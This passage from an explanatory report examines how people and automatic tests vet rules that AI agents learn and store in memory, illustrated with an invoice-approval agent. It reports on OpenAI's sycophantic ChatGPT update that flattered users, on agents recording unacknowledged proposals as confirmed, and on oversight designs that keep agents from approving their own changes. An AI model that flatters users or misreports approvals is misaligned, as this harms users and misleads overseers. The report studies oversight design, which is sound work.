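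Zhang then let the nightly changes take effect without approval for five weeks. The code checked 56 changes and again rejected none. Zhang later removed 11 of the 19 rules the agent had added, typically about a week after they took effect. Zhang was both the only operator and one of the study's authors, and doesn't claim that the removed rules were all wrong. The episode is still good evidence that a person may object to changes that pass every automatic check.

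Omran and colleagues demonstrate working software, with a public example that processes invoices, but report no measured gain in accuracy. Another paper, *RuleChef* (2026), provides some evidence that this kind of correction can help. The experimenters wrote one sentence of feedback on each of three faulty rules for finding items in text. One rule mistook case numbers such as 1432/03 for quantities. After a repair that took 92 seconds, the score for quantities rose from 5.7 to 35.6 on a 100-point scale that penalises both missed items and false finds. The other two corrected categories gained 3.4 and 0.6 points. A category that nobody criticised fell by 2.7 points, so even a narrow repair can affect other categories.

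*Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) tested whether corrections carry over to new material. The system learned from corrections on half of a set of clinical trials. On the other half, the share of values it derived correctly rose from 84.1% to 90.5%. The corrections were simulated from known right answers, so the result is weak evidence of what busy experts would achieve.

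### The invoice rule in the loop

Suppose the invoice agent returns the plumber's bill because the form is missing. The clerk opens the case in a system like Agent Gym and writes, "This should have gone through without the form." As before, the clerk doesn't mention the burst pipe. The model drafts a rule that lets repair invoices without a form continue to the remaining checks. Code then runs the rule on the 500 invoices the office received that month. The numbers below are invented, except for the first row, which follows from the earlier example.

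| Conditions in the rule | Other invoices caught | Emergencies among them |
|---|---|---|
| Repair, no form | 14 | 2 |
| Repair, no form, plumbing | 6 | 1 |
| Repair, no form, plumbing, this supplier | 2 | 0 |
| Repair, no form, plumbing, this supplier, $400 to $600 | 0 | 0 |

After three rounds of narrowing, the rule matches the plumber's bill and nothing else in the sample. It is still a bad rule, because the conditions the model found have nothing to do with why the clerk accepted the bill. If a pipe bursts next month and a different plumber comes, the agent will return that plumber's bill. If the same plumber charges $500 for replacing a tap that nobody authorised, the agent will accept the charge.

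Narrowing the rule also excluded two other emergencies, which the company would want it to catch. Agent Gym sorts other cases into unintended matches and safe non-matches, with no category for another case that the rule correctly matches. Omran and colleagues tell the model to keep rules general enough for similar future cases, but the check favors narrower rules.

The clerk now sees the final rule, the plumber's invoice and a report of no unintended matches. The report is reassuring, but a careful clerk should be suspicious of the rule's conditions and wonder why the price would matter. Showing the clerk the 14 invoices that the first draft of the rule matched would also help, because two of them were emergencies too and the clerk might then realise what the rule is missing.

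Suppose the clerk replies, "Only let it through if the repair was an emergency." The model can write that condition only if the case data contain something to test, such as a field for emergency call-outs. If that field exists, the new rule matches the plumber's bill and the two other emergencies. The code reports those two as unintended matches, perhaps after failed attempts to exclude them. The clerk can open both and approve the rule despite the warning. If the field doesn't exist, the company has to start recording emergencies before any rule can depend on them.

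The warning also depends on which invoices are sampled. If the code had used 50 invoices chosen at random from the company's usual mix, there would have been a 22% chance that none was a repair invoice without a form. In that case, the clerk would have seen the original, much too broad rule with no warning.

### Comparing old and new text

Agent Gym works well for rules with exact conditions, but much of what agents store is ordinary text that code can't apply to past cases. A simpler design shows the reviewer how the stored text would change. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a common format for agent memory in which software can hold a request to add, delete or merge entries until a person approves it. The review screen compares the request with the existing entries, and the agent can attach its reasons. A pending entry is stored in the database with a marker that excludes it from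 every search, so it can't affect the agent's work before it is approved.

The reviewer can approve the entry, reject it, merge it with an existing one or delete an older entry that it makes obsolete. Comparing the old and new text works very well for a fact. If the proposed change is to a supplier's account number, the reviewer sees both numbers and can check the new one against the supplier's records. The comparison is much less informative for the repair rule. The old text is blank because there was no earlier rule, and the new text is one sensible-looking sentence. The screen doesn't show that 14 other invoices a month would match the rule.

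Approving entries one at a time also makes it harder to see how they combine. One entry might let emergency repairs skip the form, and another might treat any call-out after 5 p.m. as an emergency. Each is defensible, but together they exempt every evening call-out from the form. A reviewer who sees the second entry a month after the first may not make the connection.

The screen must also show the current version of the text being changed. AllPath's nightly proposals waited a median of 8.8 hours for a decision, and one waited more than three days, over a weekend. A strategy could change in that time. While building the system, its developers found that approving an outdated proposal could silently undo a newer safeguard against losses. AllPath now recalculates the comparison whenever the operator opens a proposal, and warns if the strategy has changed since the agent wrote it. On approval,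 code applies the change only if the file is byte-for-byte identical to the one the agent started from. When the operator's chat agent drafts a newer version of the same change, the older draft's approval link stops working. A memory store that 40 offices write to would need this protection even more than one trader's files do.

Approval in memorywire is off by default, so developers must request it for particular writes or set a policy that does. They can also have the software stop asking after a reviewer has made the same decision a certain number of times. This saves work on routine entries, but its safety depends on which decisions the software counts as the same. If a reviewer has approved ten changes to suppliers' addresses, and the software treats a new bank account as the same kind of change, the eleventh could redirect payments without review.

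Munirathinam has not yet tested the review screen with outside users. A planned study of 10 to 20 people would mainly measure whether the screen makes review faster than approving everything blindly. That comparison is strange because blind approval takes almost no time and catches no bad entries. The number of bad entries people catch would be a more useful measure.

### Reviewing a rewritten memory store

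Anthropic offers a feature called dreaming, still in research preview, for agents that run on its platform. Agents add to their memory as they work, and over time the store fills with duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Dreams*, a Claude model reads one memory store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions, then produces a new store. It merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds patterns it found in the transcripts. This takes from minutes to a few hours.

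The dream writes to a separate copy of the memory store and never changes the original. When it finishes, the customer can inspect the copy and either connect it to future sessions or discard it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) says customers can instead let dreaming update memory automatically.

Some things are easier to judge when the reviewer gets a whole new store rather than individual changes. The reviewer can see how entries fit together and more easily spot a contradiction between two offices' rules. The customer can also run the same past tasks with the old and new stores and compare the results, which is difficult when changes arrive one by one over several months.

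Finding a single bad entry is harder. Suppose the company's store has 200 entries and a dream changes 60 of them, 59 for the better. Discarding the new store would lose 59 improvements, and adopting it unchanged would let in one faulty rule. The reviewer can edit or delete individual memories in the new store, but has to find the faulty one first. Ordinary software can list the differences between the two stores, but if the dream has merged five entries into one, the list will show five deletions and an addition, and the reviewer will have to work out whether anything was lost. This is worth checking because *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* reports experiments in which summarising spoiled correct lessons.

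Replacing contradicted entries with the latest value is also risky for the invoice company. Its policy on forms may be years old, while the clerk accepted the plumber's bill in March. A dream that treats the acceptance as newer information could replace the policy with the exception. Although the latest value is usually right for a supplier's phone number, who set a policy matters more than how recent it is.

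Customers can give a dream written instructions, such as which topics to focus on or what to leave unchanged. The company could ask it to preserve all payment policies, for example. Instructions to alter a particular sentence generally have no effect, because the dream writes a new synthesis instead of editing the old text. A reviewer can also watch what the dream reads and writes while it runs, or read the transcript afterwards. This could help explain a puzzling entry, though few people will want to spend hours on it.

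Timing is also a problem. The dream starts by copying the original store, so anything agents learn after that would presumably be missing from the new version. An office that corrects an account number on Monday afternoon could lose the correction if the company adopts Monday morning's dream on Tuesday.

### What the reviewer can decide

Proposals often need more possible outcomes than approval or rejection. Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents*, an IBM Research report, that a system that only adds entries will accumulate duplicates, stale advice and contradictions. They list six possible outcomes for a new item, which apply to the invoice company as follows.

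| Decision | What happens to the store | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Add | The proposal becomes a new entry | Emergency repairs may go through without the form |
| Edit | An existing entry changes | The emergency rule now also requires a clerk to request the form afterwards |
| Merge | Overlapping entries become one | Two offices' rules on burst pipes become one rule on emergency repairs |
| Replace | A new entry takes over from an old one | A supplier's confirmed new account number replaces the old number |
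| Quarantine | The system keeps the item but agents can't use it | A supplier's note claims that head office has waived the form |
| Reject | Nothing changes | All repair invoices may go through without the form |

Quarantine is useful when the reviewer doesn't yet know enough to approve or reject a change. Someone can ask head office about the supplier's claim, and if nobody there has heard of a waiver, the quarantined note, which a plain rejection might have discarded, is evidence of attempted fraud.

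Many products give the reviewer a shorter list of options. *How we built Memory Review*, from the coding assistant company Augment Code, describes how a user can approve, edit or discard each memory the assistant proposes. Those three options are probably enough when the memory affects only one person's project and that person already knows the background.

The reviewer can also decide that the system should learn nothing from a case. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a tool that checks contracts against an organisation's policies. Before changing the tool, legal experts work out whether it misread the contract, combined its rules wrongly or met an unusual case. They make the narrowest correction that fixes the problem. In one example, they recorded an exception for a single contract and left the rules alone. The clerk could do the same with the plumber's bill, which would get the plumber paid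 without affecting any other invoice. If emergencies keep coming up, the company can write a rule later, based on more than one case.

Jayaram and colleagues also want merges to either finish completely or change nothing, so that an agent never retrieves half-merged advice. Their software does not yet have formal rules for such transactions. O'Brien (2026), in *Who Governs What an Agent Learns?*, calls for mechanisms that make an agent's freedom to act depend on an approved model of the world. For the invoice agent, this could mean that it can propose any lesson but can pay a bill only under a policy that someone has accepted.

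### Who proposes and who approves

Agents, users and managers can all have good ideas for rules, so there is little reason to restrict who may propose one, but approval needs tighter limits. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) separates four decisions: what to propose, whether the evidence goes beyond the original case, who may change what agents share, and which users should receive the change. The clerk is well placed to decide what to propose about the plumber's bill, but has no particular knowledge of the other 39 offices and in most companies would have no authority over their payments.

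The agent should not be able to approve anything. AllPath's agent can propose new trading rules but cannot accept them. Its proposals also cannot change whether a strategy needs the operator's permission to trade, or whether the system monitors that strategy. Jayaram and colleagues go further and give the agent no access to the tools for merging and inspecting memories, which people use through a separate interface.

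In Agent Gym, an expert can approve a correction rule for particular cases, but permanent changes to the rules book or the agent's own logic need approval from several people responsible for the system. Omran and colleagues want to stop anyone from adding a malicious rule or changing policy without authority. The extra approval is also useful because mistakes in the rules book can do more harm. A bad correction rule affects only the cases that match its conditions, and someone can switch it off. The rules book also guides the drafting of new rules, and a separate program uses it to check the agent's decisions. If the rules book wrongly exempted repairs from needing a form, the agent could approve all 480 improper invoices a month and the checking program would not flag them.

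The expert who made the complaint normally also approves the resulting rule if it is an ordinary correction. The model writes the rule from the expert's account, so an early misunderstanding can easily survive the approval. This is fine for one office's date format. A rule that covers every office should be approved by somebody else, preferably someone who can see all 600 repair invoices that arrive without a form each month. Omran and colleagues say that some rules may need a manager's approval after the expert's. The second approval adds little if the manager just trusts the expert, so the manager should also see the cases the rule matches.

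A second approver also needs a place to find proposals awaiting approval. The expert in Agent Gym can decide during the conversation that produced the rule, but a manager at head office is not part of that conversation. Omran and colleagues acknowledge that their current software has no review queue, so a company with many offices would have to build one.

The company would also have to decide what happens if nobody responds. In *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (2026), teams of AI agents review each other's proposals for new team members. A proposal passes this stage once a majority of the other agents who worked on the task have commented on it, or 180 seconds after its last edit, even if they haven't. The time limit keeps an experiment moving, and the proposal must pass another check before the change takes effect. If the company treated silence as consent for shared payment rules, it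 would approve the most rules when its reviewers were busiest. The safer default is to leave the rule pending and keep returning invoices that lack the form, even though some plumbers will wait longer for their money.

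## Automatic tests before a change is accepted

Agent Gym's check for unintended matches shows a reviewer which past cases a rule would affect, but not whether the agent would handle them better. A company can find that out with an acceptance test, which runs the agent with and without the proposed change on a set of past cases with known right answers and compares the results case by case.

### Repairs and regressions

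A repair is a case that the agent gets wrong without the change and right with it. A regression is the opposite, a case that used to work and no longer does. With $F$ repairs and $B$ regressions among $N$ cases, accuracy changes by

$$\frac{F-B}{N}.$$

Overall accuracy reflects only the difference between repairs and regressions, so a net gain can hide new failures. A change that fixes 5 cases and breaks none raises accuracy as much as one that fixes 50 and breaks 45, but people may have come to rely on the 45 cases that the second change breaks.

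Suppose the invoice company tests a new rule on 200 past invoices, of which the agent handles 160 correctly without it. The rule repairs 9 and breaks 4, so accuracy rises by 2.5 points, from 80% to 82.5%. If the rule really made no difference, each of the 13 changed answers would be equally likely to be a repair or a regression, like a coin toss. The chance of at least 9 repairs would be

$$\frac{1}{2^{13}}\sum_{k=9}^{13}\binom{13}{k}=\frac{1093}{8192}\approx 0.13.$$

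This calculation is called a one-sided sign test, and researchers usually want a result below 0.05. If the proportions were the same in 400 invoices (18 repairs and 8 regressions), the chance would be about 0.04. Accuracy would still rise by 2.5 points, but the evidence for the improvement would be much stronger.

### An unchanged system also changes its answers

Some answers change from one run to the next because the model picks its words partly at random. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve agent set-ups ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. The best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Turning the models' deliberate randomness down to zero didn't eliminate the variation, because the software and hardware that run a model also introduce small variations. Two attempts at a task often diverged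 within the first few percent of the text and ended up with different strategies. The invoice rule's 2.5 points could easily be a difference of this kind.

*Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in systems that automatically redesign an agent's memory. In each round, such a system tests its current version on a set of questions, diagnoses the failures, makes a change, and keeps it if the score rises. The study covered four methods. EvolveMem adjusts how the agent searches its memory store, MemPro rewrites the program that manages the memory, GEPA rewrites prompts, and AutoResearchClaw, an automated research loop, edits settings and, in some variants, prompts. The questions came from LoCoMo, Mem-Gallery and LongMemEval, three benchmarks about past conversations.

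The version that each system had selected was tested three more times without any changes. On LoCoMo, about 3% of answers flipped between right and wrong in the systems scored by word overlap, and about 10% in those scored by a language model. The invoice rule changed 6.5% of answers, which is between those two rates.

Fang and colleagues set the noise threshold at twice the standard deviation of the differences between repeated tests. Depending on the method, 50% to 96% of the revisions accepted on LoCoMo changed the score by less than this threshold, as did 44% to 83% of those accepted on LongMemEval. Some of these revisions may have been real improvements, but testing each version only once cannot show which.

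In one retest, the unchanged starting version of MemPro answered the same 462 questions, in three sets, again. It got 39 of its 117 earlier failures right and 22 of its 345 earlier successes wrong, so its score rose 3.7 points without any change to the system. A sign test gives a p-value of about 0.02 for that result, so an unchanged system passed a test that the invoice rule failed. That may be chance, but it is a good reason to run the old version several times before comparing anything with it.

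### Why well-aimed changes still break things

An agent with a memory can fail because it never saved the relevant fact, didn't retrieve it, or retrieved it and still answered wrongly. Fang and colleagues located each failure by supplying the missing piece and checking whether the answer became correct. In EvolveMem and the original version of AutoResearchClaw, 28 edits targeted the stage where most of the traceable failures occurred, and 17 of them raised the score by more than the noise. Only 1 of the other 42 edits did. Correct diagnosis is clearly valuable, but the systems were bad at it. In EvolveMem, 56 of 67 proposals missed the stage that mattered most.

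Well-targeted edits didn't cause fewer regressions, though. In these two systems, both kinds of edit broke about 4% to 6% of previously correct answers. The main reason is that every question uses the same components. Changing a search setting to help with dates also changes what the agent retrieves for questions about names. Across three systems, 427 of 499 regressions were on questions for which the edit had changed the retrieved material. Two edits to a shared answer prompt didn't change that material but still broke 12.5% of correct answers. This favours rules with narrow conditions over edits to an agent's standing instructions, because a rule about emergency repairs doesn't affect most invoices.

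Fang and colleagues approximate an edit's effect on accuracy, apart from random flips, as

$$(1-p)\,\phi\,r - p\,h,$$

where $p$ is the accuracy before the edit, $\phi$ the share of failures that the edit targets, $r$ the share of those it repairs, and $h$ the share of right answers it breaks. Take some invented values. An early edit with $p=0.6$, $\phi=0.75$, $r=0.5$ and $h=0.05$ gains 15 points from repairs and loses 3 to regressions. Later, accuracy has reached 0.8 and the edit's target makes up only 30% of the remaining failures. An equally skilful edit now gains 3 points and loses 4.

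In experiments on 18 combinations of system and benchmark, revisions always repaired fewer answers in the second half of a run than in the first. In 16 of the 18, the later revisions broke at least as many answers as they repaired. Many recorded repairs were also illusory. Of 98 answers recorded as late repairs in MemPro, only 4 were wrong in all three tests of the old version and right in all three tests of the new one.

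To reduce these losses, Fang and colleagues modified MemPro to test every version twice and tell the agent which failures recurred. If a revision broke answers that had been reliably right, the agent got one chance to narrow it. In a step they call paired acceptance, the system then counted only repairs $f$ and regressions $b$ that held in both tests, and accepted the revision if $f$ was larger than $b$ and

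$$\frac{f-b}{\sqrt{f+b}} \ge 1.$$

This requirement is lenient, and the paper describes the threshold as a design choice, not a significance test. The invoice rule would pass with a value of 1.4 if all 13 of its changed answers held up.

On questions not used for development, MemPro improved on the starting version by about 3 to 5 points in accuracy both with and without the new safeguards, so the gain is hard to credit to them. In the main comparison, it gained 3.8 points without the safeguards and 3.5 with them. In a second comparison, using a different model, it gained 3.2 points without them and 4.8 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The safeguards more clearly improved consistency. In the main comparison, the standard deviation between runs fell from 2.00 points to 0.29, so a company running the process once would have a much better idea of what accuracy to expect.

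The modified version's accuracy rose by 16 points on the questions used to choose revisions, several times the gain on new questions. A company should therefore set aside some past cases that it doesn't use to draft changes or decide whether to accept them. Otherwise it will greatly overestimate how much its agent has learned.

### Testing one change after another

Accepting every change that raises the score is a bigger problem when an agent keeps proposing changes. A useless change that flips a few answers at random raises the score nearly half the time, so a hundred such proposals could leave dozens of pointless rules in the memory store. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares this to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on the same data and believes whichever ones succeed.

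PACE is an acceptance test that works like a series of bets. It starts with a wealth of 1 and ignores cases where the change makes no difference. Each case the change fixes multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and each case it breaks multiplies the wealth by 0.5. If the change is useless, fixes and breaks are equally likely and the average multiplier is 1, so the wealth isn't expected to grow. Ville's inequality then guarantees at most a 1 in 20 chance that the wealth ever reaches 20. PACE accepts the change as soon as the wealth reaches 20 and rejects it if the cases run out first.

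The limit holds however often someone looks at the running total. An ordinary sign test doesn't have this property, since a tester who checks after every case and stops at a good moment will accept far too many useless changes. For the invoice rule, the final wealth is

$$1.5^9 \times 0.5^4 \approx 2.4,$$

so PACE would reject it. The only exception is if the first eight changed answers all happened to be repairs, which is true of fewer than 1% of possible orderings.

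ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models while another model repeatedly edited their prompts. In one experiment, the prompt for school mathematics problems began with a deliberately harmful instruction, so there was one real improvement to find. The usual rule of keeping any change that raised the score accepted about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them did not improve results on new problems. PACE accepted only the real improvement, and used about 18% fewer test problems because it could stop early. When there was no large improvement to find, the usual rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, while PACE accepted fewer than one. The smallest model's score fell by 4.9 points under the usual rule.

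A simpler paired test with a fixed number of cases did about as well in these comparisons, so most of the benefit comes from requiring statistical evidence at all. The 1-in-20 limit applies to each change separately, so about five of a hundred useless changes could still pass. The limit also holds only if a useless change is no more likely to fix a test case than to break it, which may not be true if the agent wrote the change after seeing those cases.

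Because of this caution, PACE can reject useful changes with small or rare effects. Real emergencies account for only 0.6% of the company's invoices. PACE would accept a correct rule about them only after at least eight repairs and no regressions, and the company would have to test about 1,300 randomly chosen invoices to find eight emergencies. Testing only emergencies would be much faster, but the company would then learn nothing about the rule's effect on other invoices.

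### Testing a lesson outside its origin

It is better to choose several kinds of test case deliberately. *When Should Agents Remember?* used four groups of test cases to study lessons agents had drawn from finished tasks. Here the groups are applied to the rule that repair invoices don't need a work authorization form.

| Group | Invoice example, always without the form | Result with the rule |
|---|---|---|
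| Source replay: the original case with small variations | The plumber's bill with a different date | Rightly accepted |
| Near transfer: the same pattern in a new setting | An electrician's bill after a night-time power failure | Rightly accepted |
| Boundary contrast: similar on the surface, but the lesson shouldn't apply | A plumber's bill for replacing a tap that nobody authorised | Wrongly accepted |
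| Archived success: a past case the agent already handled correctly | A roofer's bill that the agent rightly returned last month | Wrongly accepted |

Source replay can't reveal a condition that is missing from a broad lesson. Every variation of the plumber's bill involves a burst pipe, so the fault appears only in a test case that looks similar but isn't an emergency.

Before the paper's system stores a lesson, it runs a falsification gate, an acceptance test designed to prove the lesson wrong. The system first rewrites the lesson as a condition, a change in behaviour, an expected effect and an automatic check. It then applies the lesson temporarily to 8 cases where it should help, 16 chosen to expose a rule that is too broad, and 16 that the agent already handles well. To be accepted, the lesson must raise the average score on the first set by at least 3 points, fail on no more than 5%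 of the second, and lower the average on the third by no more than 1 point. If a lesson helps but fails on a recognisable group of cases, the system narrows the condition once and tests again.

With 16 cases, a 5% failure limit allows no failures, because one failure would be 6.25%. A rule that fails on one in ten such cases would still have a 19% chance of passing all 16.

In one run, the gate accepted 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected another 101 that had helped enough on the first set, all of which a system that checked only for improvement would have stored. On average, these 101 failed on 23% of the cases designed to expose their flaws, compared with 1.3% for the accepted lessons.

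The experimenters also removed or replaced parts of the gate. With the full gate, 3.6% of accepted lessons did harm on separate test cases. This rose to 10.6% without the cases designed to expose broad rules, and to 9.4% when a language model's opinion replaced the automatic checks. The full gate also had the highest success rate on web tasks, at 39.8%, compared with 37.4% without those cases and 36.7% with the model's opinion. But the method works only where a program can check the result. A program can check whether an invoice was paid more easily than whether a reply to an angry supplier was tactful.

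### Treating changes as software releases

*AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) applies to agents the regression tests that software developers run before releasing a new version. In each round, a language model first describes the current agent's failures without seeing its prompts or code. Scripts then count the most common kinds of failure, and the system writes one set of changes to address them, producing a single release candidate. The system runs this candidate on the same cases as the current version, then accepts or discards the whole set of changes.

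The decision depends on individual repairs and regressions as well as the total. In a test of agents that use software tools, AgentDevel rejected a candidate that repaired 42 cases and broke 28, despite the net gain of 14, because it treats breaking a working case as worse than leaving a broken one unrepaired. None of the eight candidates it accepted broke more than 5 cases. Paired acceptance would have accepted the rejected candidate if its changes had held up on retesting, since the net gain of 14 divided by the square root of the 70 changed cases is 1.7.

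AgentDevel doesn't prescribe a threshold. One simple option is to choose a weight $w$ and require

$$F > wB.$$

With $w=2$, the candidate with 42 repairs and 28 regressions fails, and the invoice rule just passes, with 9 repairs against a weighted regression count of 8. With $w=3$, the invoice rule fails too. The right weight depends on how much harm the errors do. Wrongly accepting an invoice may lose the money for good, while wrongly returning one delays payment by a few days.

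In an experiment on web tasks, removing this gate slightly raised final success, from 34.2% to 35.0%, but it also raised the number of regressions from 18 to 95 and the number of "bad releases" from zero to four. A bad release was one with more regressions than a preset limit, so it isn't surprising that a gate against regressions prevented them. The experiment is more useful as an estimate of how much the gate lowers average performance, which was by less than a percentage point. That loss seems acceptable for a payment system, but the gate may not be worth the trouble for an assistant that suggests recipes.

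### Trying a change on part of the live work

After a change passes on past cases, a company can try it on a small share of current cases before releasing it to everyone. If the invoice company tried the faulty rule in 2 of its 40 offices, it would wrongly accept 24 invoices a month instead of 480. The agents in those offices should keep their records out of the shared memory store during the trial. Otherwise, agents in the other 38 offices could copy the faulty rule from those records, through error reproduction.

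Amazon's cloud service now lets customers split live traffic between two versions of an agent and compare the outcomes, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore introduces new optimization capabilities to continuously improve agents* (2026). AWS's documentation, *A/B testing*, places this step after tests on stored cases and before full release.

A trial can fail to reveal a faulty rule if the company measures the wrong things. Suppliers don't complain when they get paid without a form, and the agent handles their invoices faster because it returns fewer of them. If the company measured only complaints and processing time, the faulty rule would look like an improvement. To find the fault, someone has to check a sample of the accepted invoices against the policy.

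OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 ChatGPT update trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update generally did well in tests on stored cases, and the small number of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. After release, it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. No test in the release process measured flattery, and users' approval was a poor substitute because people often enjoy being flattered.

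OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together. Anthropic had a similar experience in April 2026, when it told its coding agent, Claude Code, to be less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, this instruction made the agent's code worse, and Anthropic withdrew it after four days. So a company that tests each learned rule separately should also test the whole memory store from time to time.

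Small losses are hard to detect. InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic's tests had been too narrow to pick up a 3% drop in quality, and that the company planned broader tests and more gradual releases. A trial needs about 2,900 cases for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 77% at the usual 5% significance threshold. The two trial offices together receive 1,000 invoices a month, so they would need about three months. Running both versions on the same invoices would usually require fewer invoices, though only one version's decision can take effect.

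### What tests miss

The most obvious gap in these tests is rare cases. In a random sample of 200 invoices, there is a 30% chance that none is for a real emergency. A correct rule about emergencies would then change no answers, and the company might discard it as useless. A harmful rule about something equally rare would also look harmless if the sample contained no such cases. Deliberately adding rare cases helps, but only with those somebody has thought of.

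The reference answers can also be wrong. Suppose that in June the company takes its reference answers from its own payment records, which list all 1,440 invoices that the faulty rule wrongly let through as correctly accepted. If the company then tests deleting the rule, each of those invoices will count as a regression. Grading with a language model instead of reference answers is also unreliable. When Fang and colleagues had a second model grade the same answers, one version's result on new questions changed from a gain of 2.74 points to a loss of 0.15.

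Test answers that were once right can become outdated. If a company decides in July that emergency repairs above $1,000 need a phone call to head office, an agent that follows the new policy will fail every older test case in which such a bill was simply paid. The test will report regressions even though the agent is behaving correctly, so somebody has to decide which old answers no longer apply. Sometimes the way people use a system changes without a policy change. OpenAI acknowledged that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a main focus of its safety work.

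People can sometimes notice what the tests leave out. Before the ChatGPT update was released, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because the measured results were good, and later called this the wrong decision. It now says it will block a release because of such impressions even when the measurements are good. This is a single case, remembered because the testers turned out to be right, and they hadn't identified flattery as the problem. It doesn't show how often similar doubts turn out to be unfounded.

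Reading the four regressions is the most useful thing a reviewer of the invoice rule could do. The rule may be worth keeping if all four are unusual bills that a clerk would query anyway. But if one is a duplicate payment, the reviewer has good reason to reject the rule, even though the test counts that payment as only one error in 200.

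## How well human reviewers catch bad changes

Human approval improves a memory store only if reviewers reject faulty proposals at a higher rate than good ones. Suppose 10 of 100 proposed rules are faulty. A reviewer who catches 7 of them and rejects no good rules accepts 93, of which 3 are faulty, so the fault rate falls from 10% to 3.2%. A reviewer who rejects every tenth proposal without reading it accepts 90, of which about 9 are faulty, so the fault rate stays at about 10%.

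Let $p$ be the share of proposals that are faulty, $c$ the share of faulty proposals that the reviewer catches, and $r$ the share of good proposals that the reviewer wrongly rejects. The share of accepted rules that are faulty is then

$$\frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c)+(1-p)(1-r)}.$$

If the same reviewer also rejects a fifth of the good rules, the company loses 18 useful rules, and 4% of the rules it accepts are faulty. The catch rate $c$ is the number a company most needs to know, but hardly anyone has measured it for learned changes. Most of the evidence comes from people checking other kinds of AI output.

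### People reviewing proposed memories

The closest study, *MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested a coding assistant that proposes memories for the developer to accept, edit or limit to one project. Each of the 132 participants used one of three versions of the assistant to build parts of two rental websites over four sessions. The first version updated its memory automatically, the second kept its memory in a text file that participants could edit, and the third, MemoSync, asked participants to review proposed changes before it started work.

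| | Automatic | Text file | MemoSync |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well stored content matched what the participant wanted | 77.6% | 66.2% | 88.0% |
| Score on the programming tasks | 47.7% | 51.1% | 59.8% |
| Approvals, edits and similar actions per person | under 1 | under 1 | 25.3 |

MemoSync's users reported no more workload than the others, despite making more decisions. These results are encouraging, but they don't include a catch rate, because nobody planted faulty memories for the participants to find. The first row also depends on what the participants wanted. The clerk who accepted the plumber's bill might have been happy with a rule that accepts repair invoices without the form.

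Besides asking for approval, MemoSync let people choose which memories the agent would see, showed when the agent used one, and checked afterwards whether the agent had followed it. Its users already scored higher in the first session, when there was little stored memory to review, so these other features probably account for some of the gain.

Participants with the text file could read every entry, but they were the least accurate at judging what the agent remembered. One developer in a week-long trial of MemoSync had previously kept a memory file of more than 2,000 lines, which was almost impossible to review in full. Letting people inspect a memory store is a poor substitute for showing them each change.

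An approval gate must also record whether anyone approved. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined the long-term memories of two agents. Of the stored proposals the user had never acknowledged, 86% to 100% appeared as confirmed information. If the invoice agent suggests a rule and the clerk doesn't reply, it could later treat the rule as the clerk's own policy. This is a good reason to have ordinary code, rather than the agent, record approvals.

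### How people answer permission requests

Researchers know much more about what people do when an agent asks permission to act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. To measure how carefully users review requests, a study has to include some that they should refuse.

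In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The decline fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people who approve many requests stop paying close attention.

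Reviewers of learned rules would probably catch more than 13.6% of faulty ones, a rate that would lower the fault rate only from 10% to 8.8% and hardly be worth the time. The testers had no project of their own to protect, and Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an AI reviewer. Anthropic's users also reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. This isn't a catch rate, because they may simply prefer a different approach, but it shows that people will object when they have something meaningful to judge. It is relevant here because a learned rule in plain language is more like a plan than a computer command.

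In a survey of 203 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was only slightly lower among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code (61%) than among the others (67%). It was higher among developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%). Developers who knew of such problems may use agents more, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used them. Warning reviewers about the risks is therefore unlikely to be enough to ensure close review.

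People may also overestimate how well they understand what they approve. Of 115 software practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 73% thought they fully understood their agents' behaviour. In the 18 interviews that preceded the survey, almost half the participants said they understood this behaviour only partly or not at all. Interviewees often judged requests by how familiar or risky they seemed, without working out what the agent was about to do.

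### Accepting a machine's suggestion

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount contradictory information. Reviewers are exposed to this bias whenever a model writes a plausible rule and they only have to approve it.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes produced code that passed the visible tests but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent. They found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

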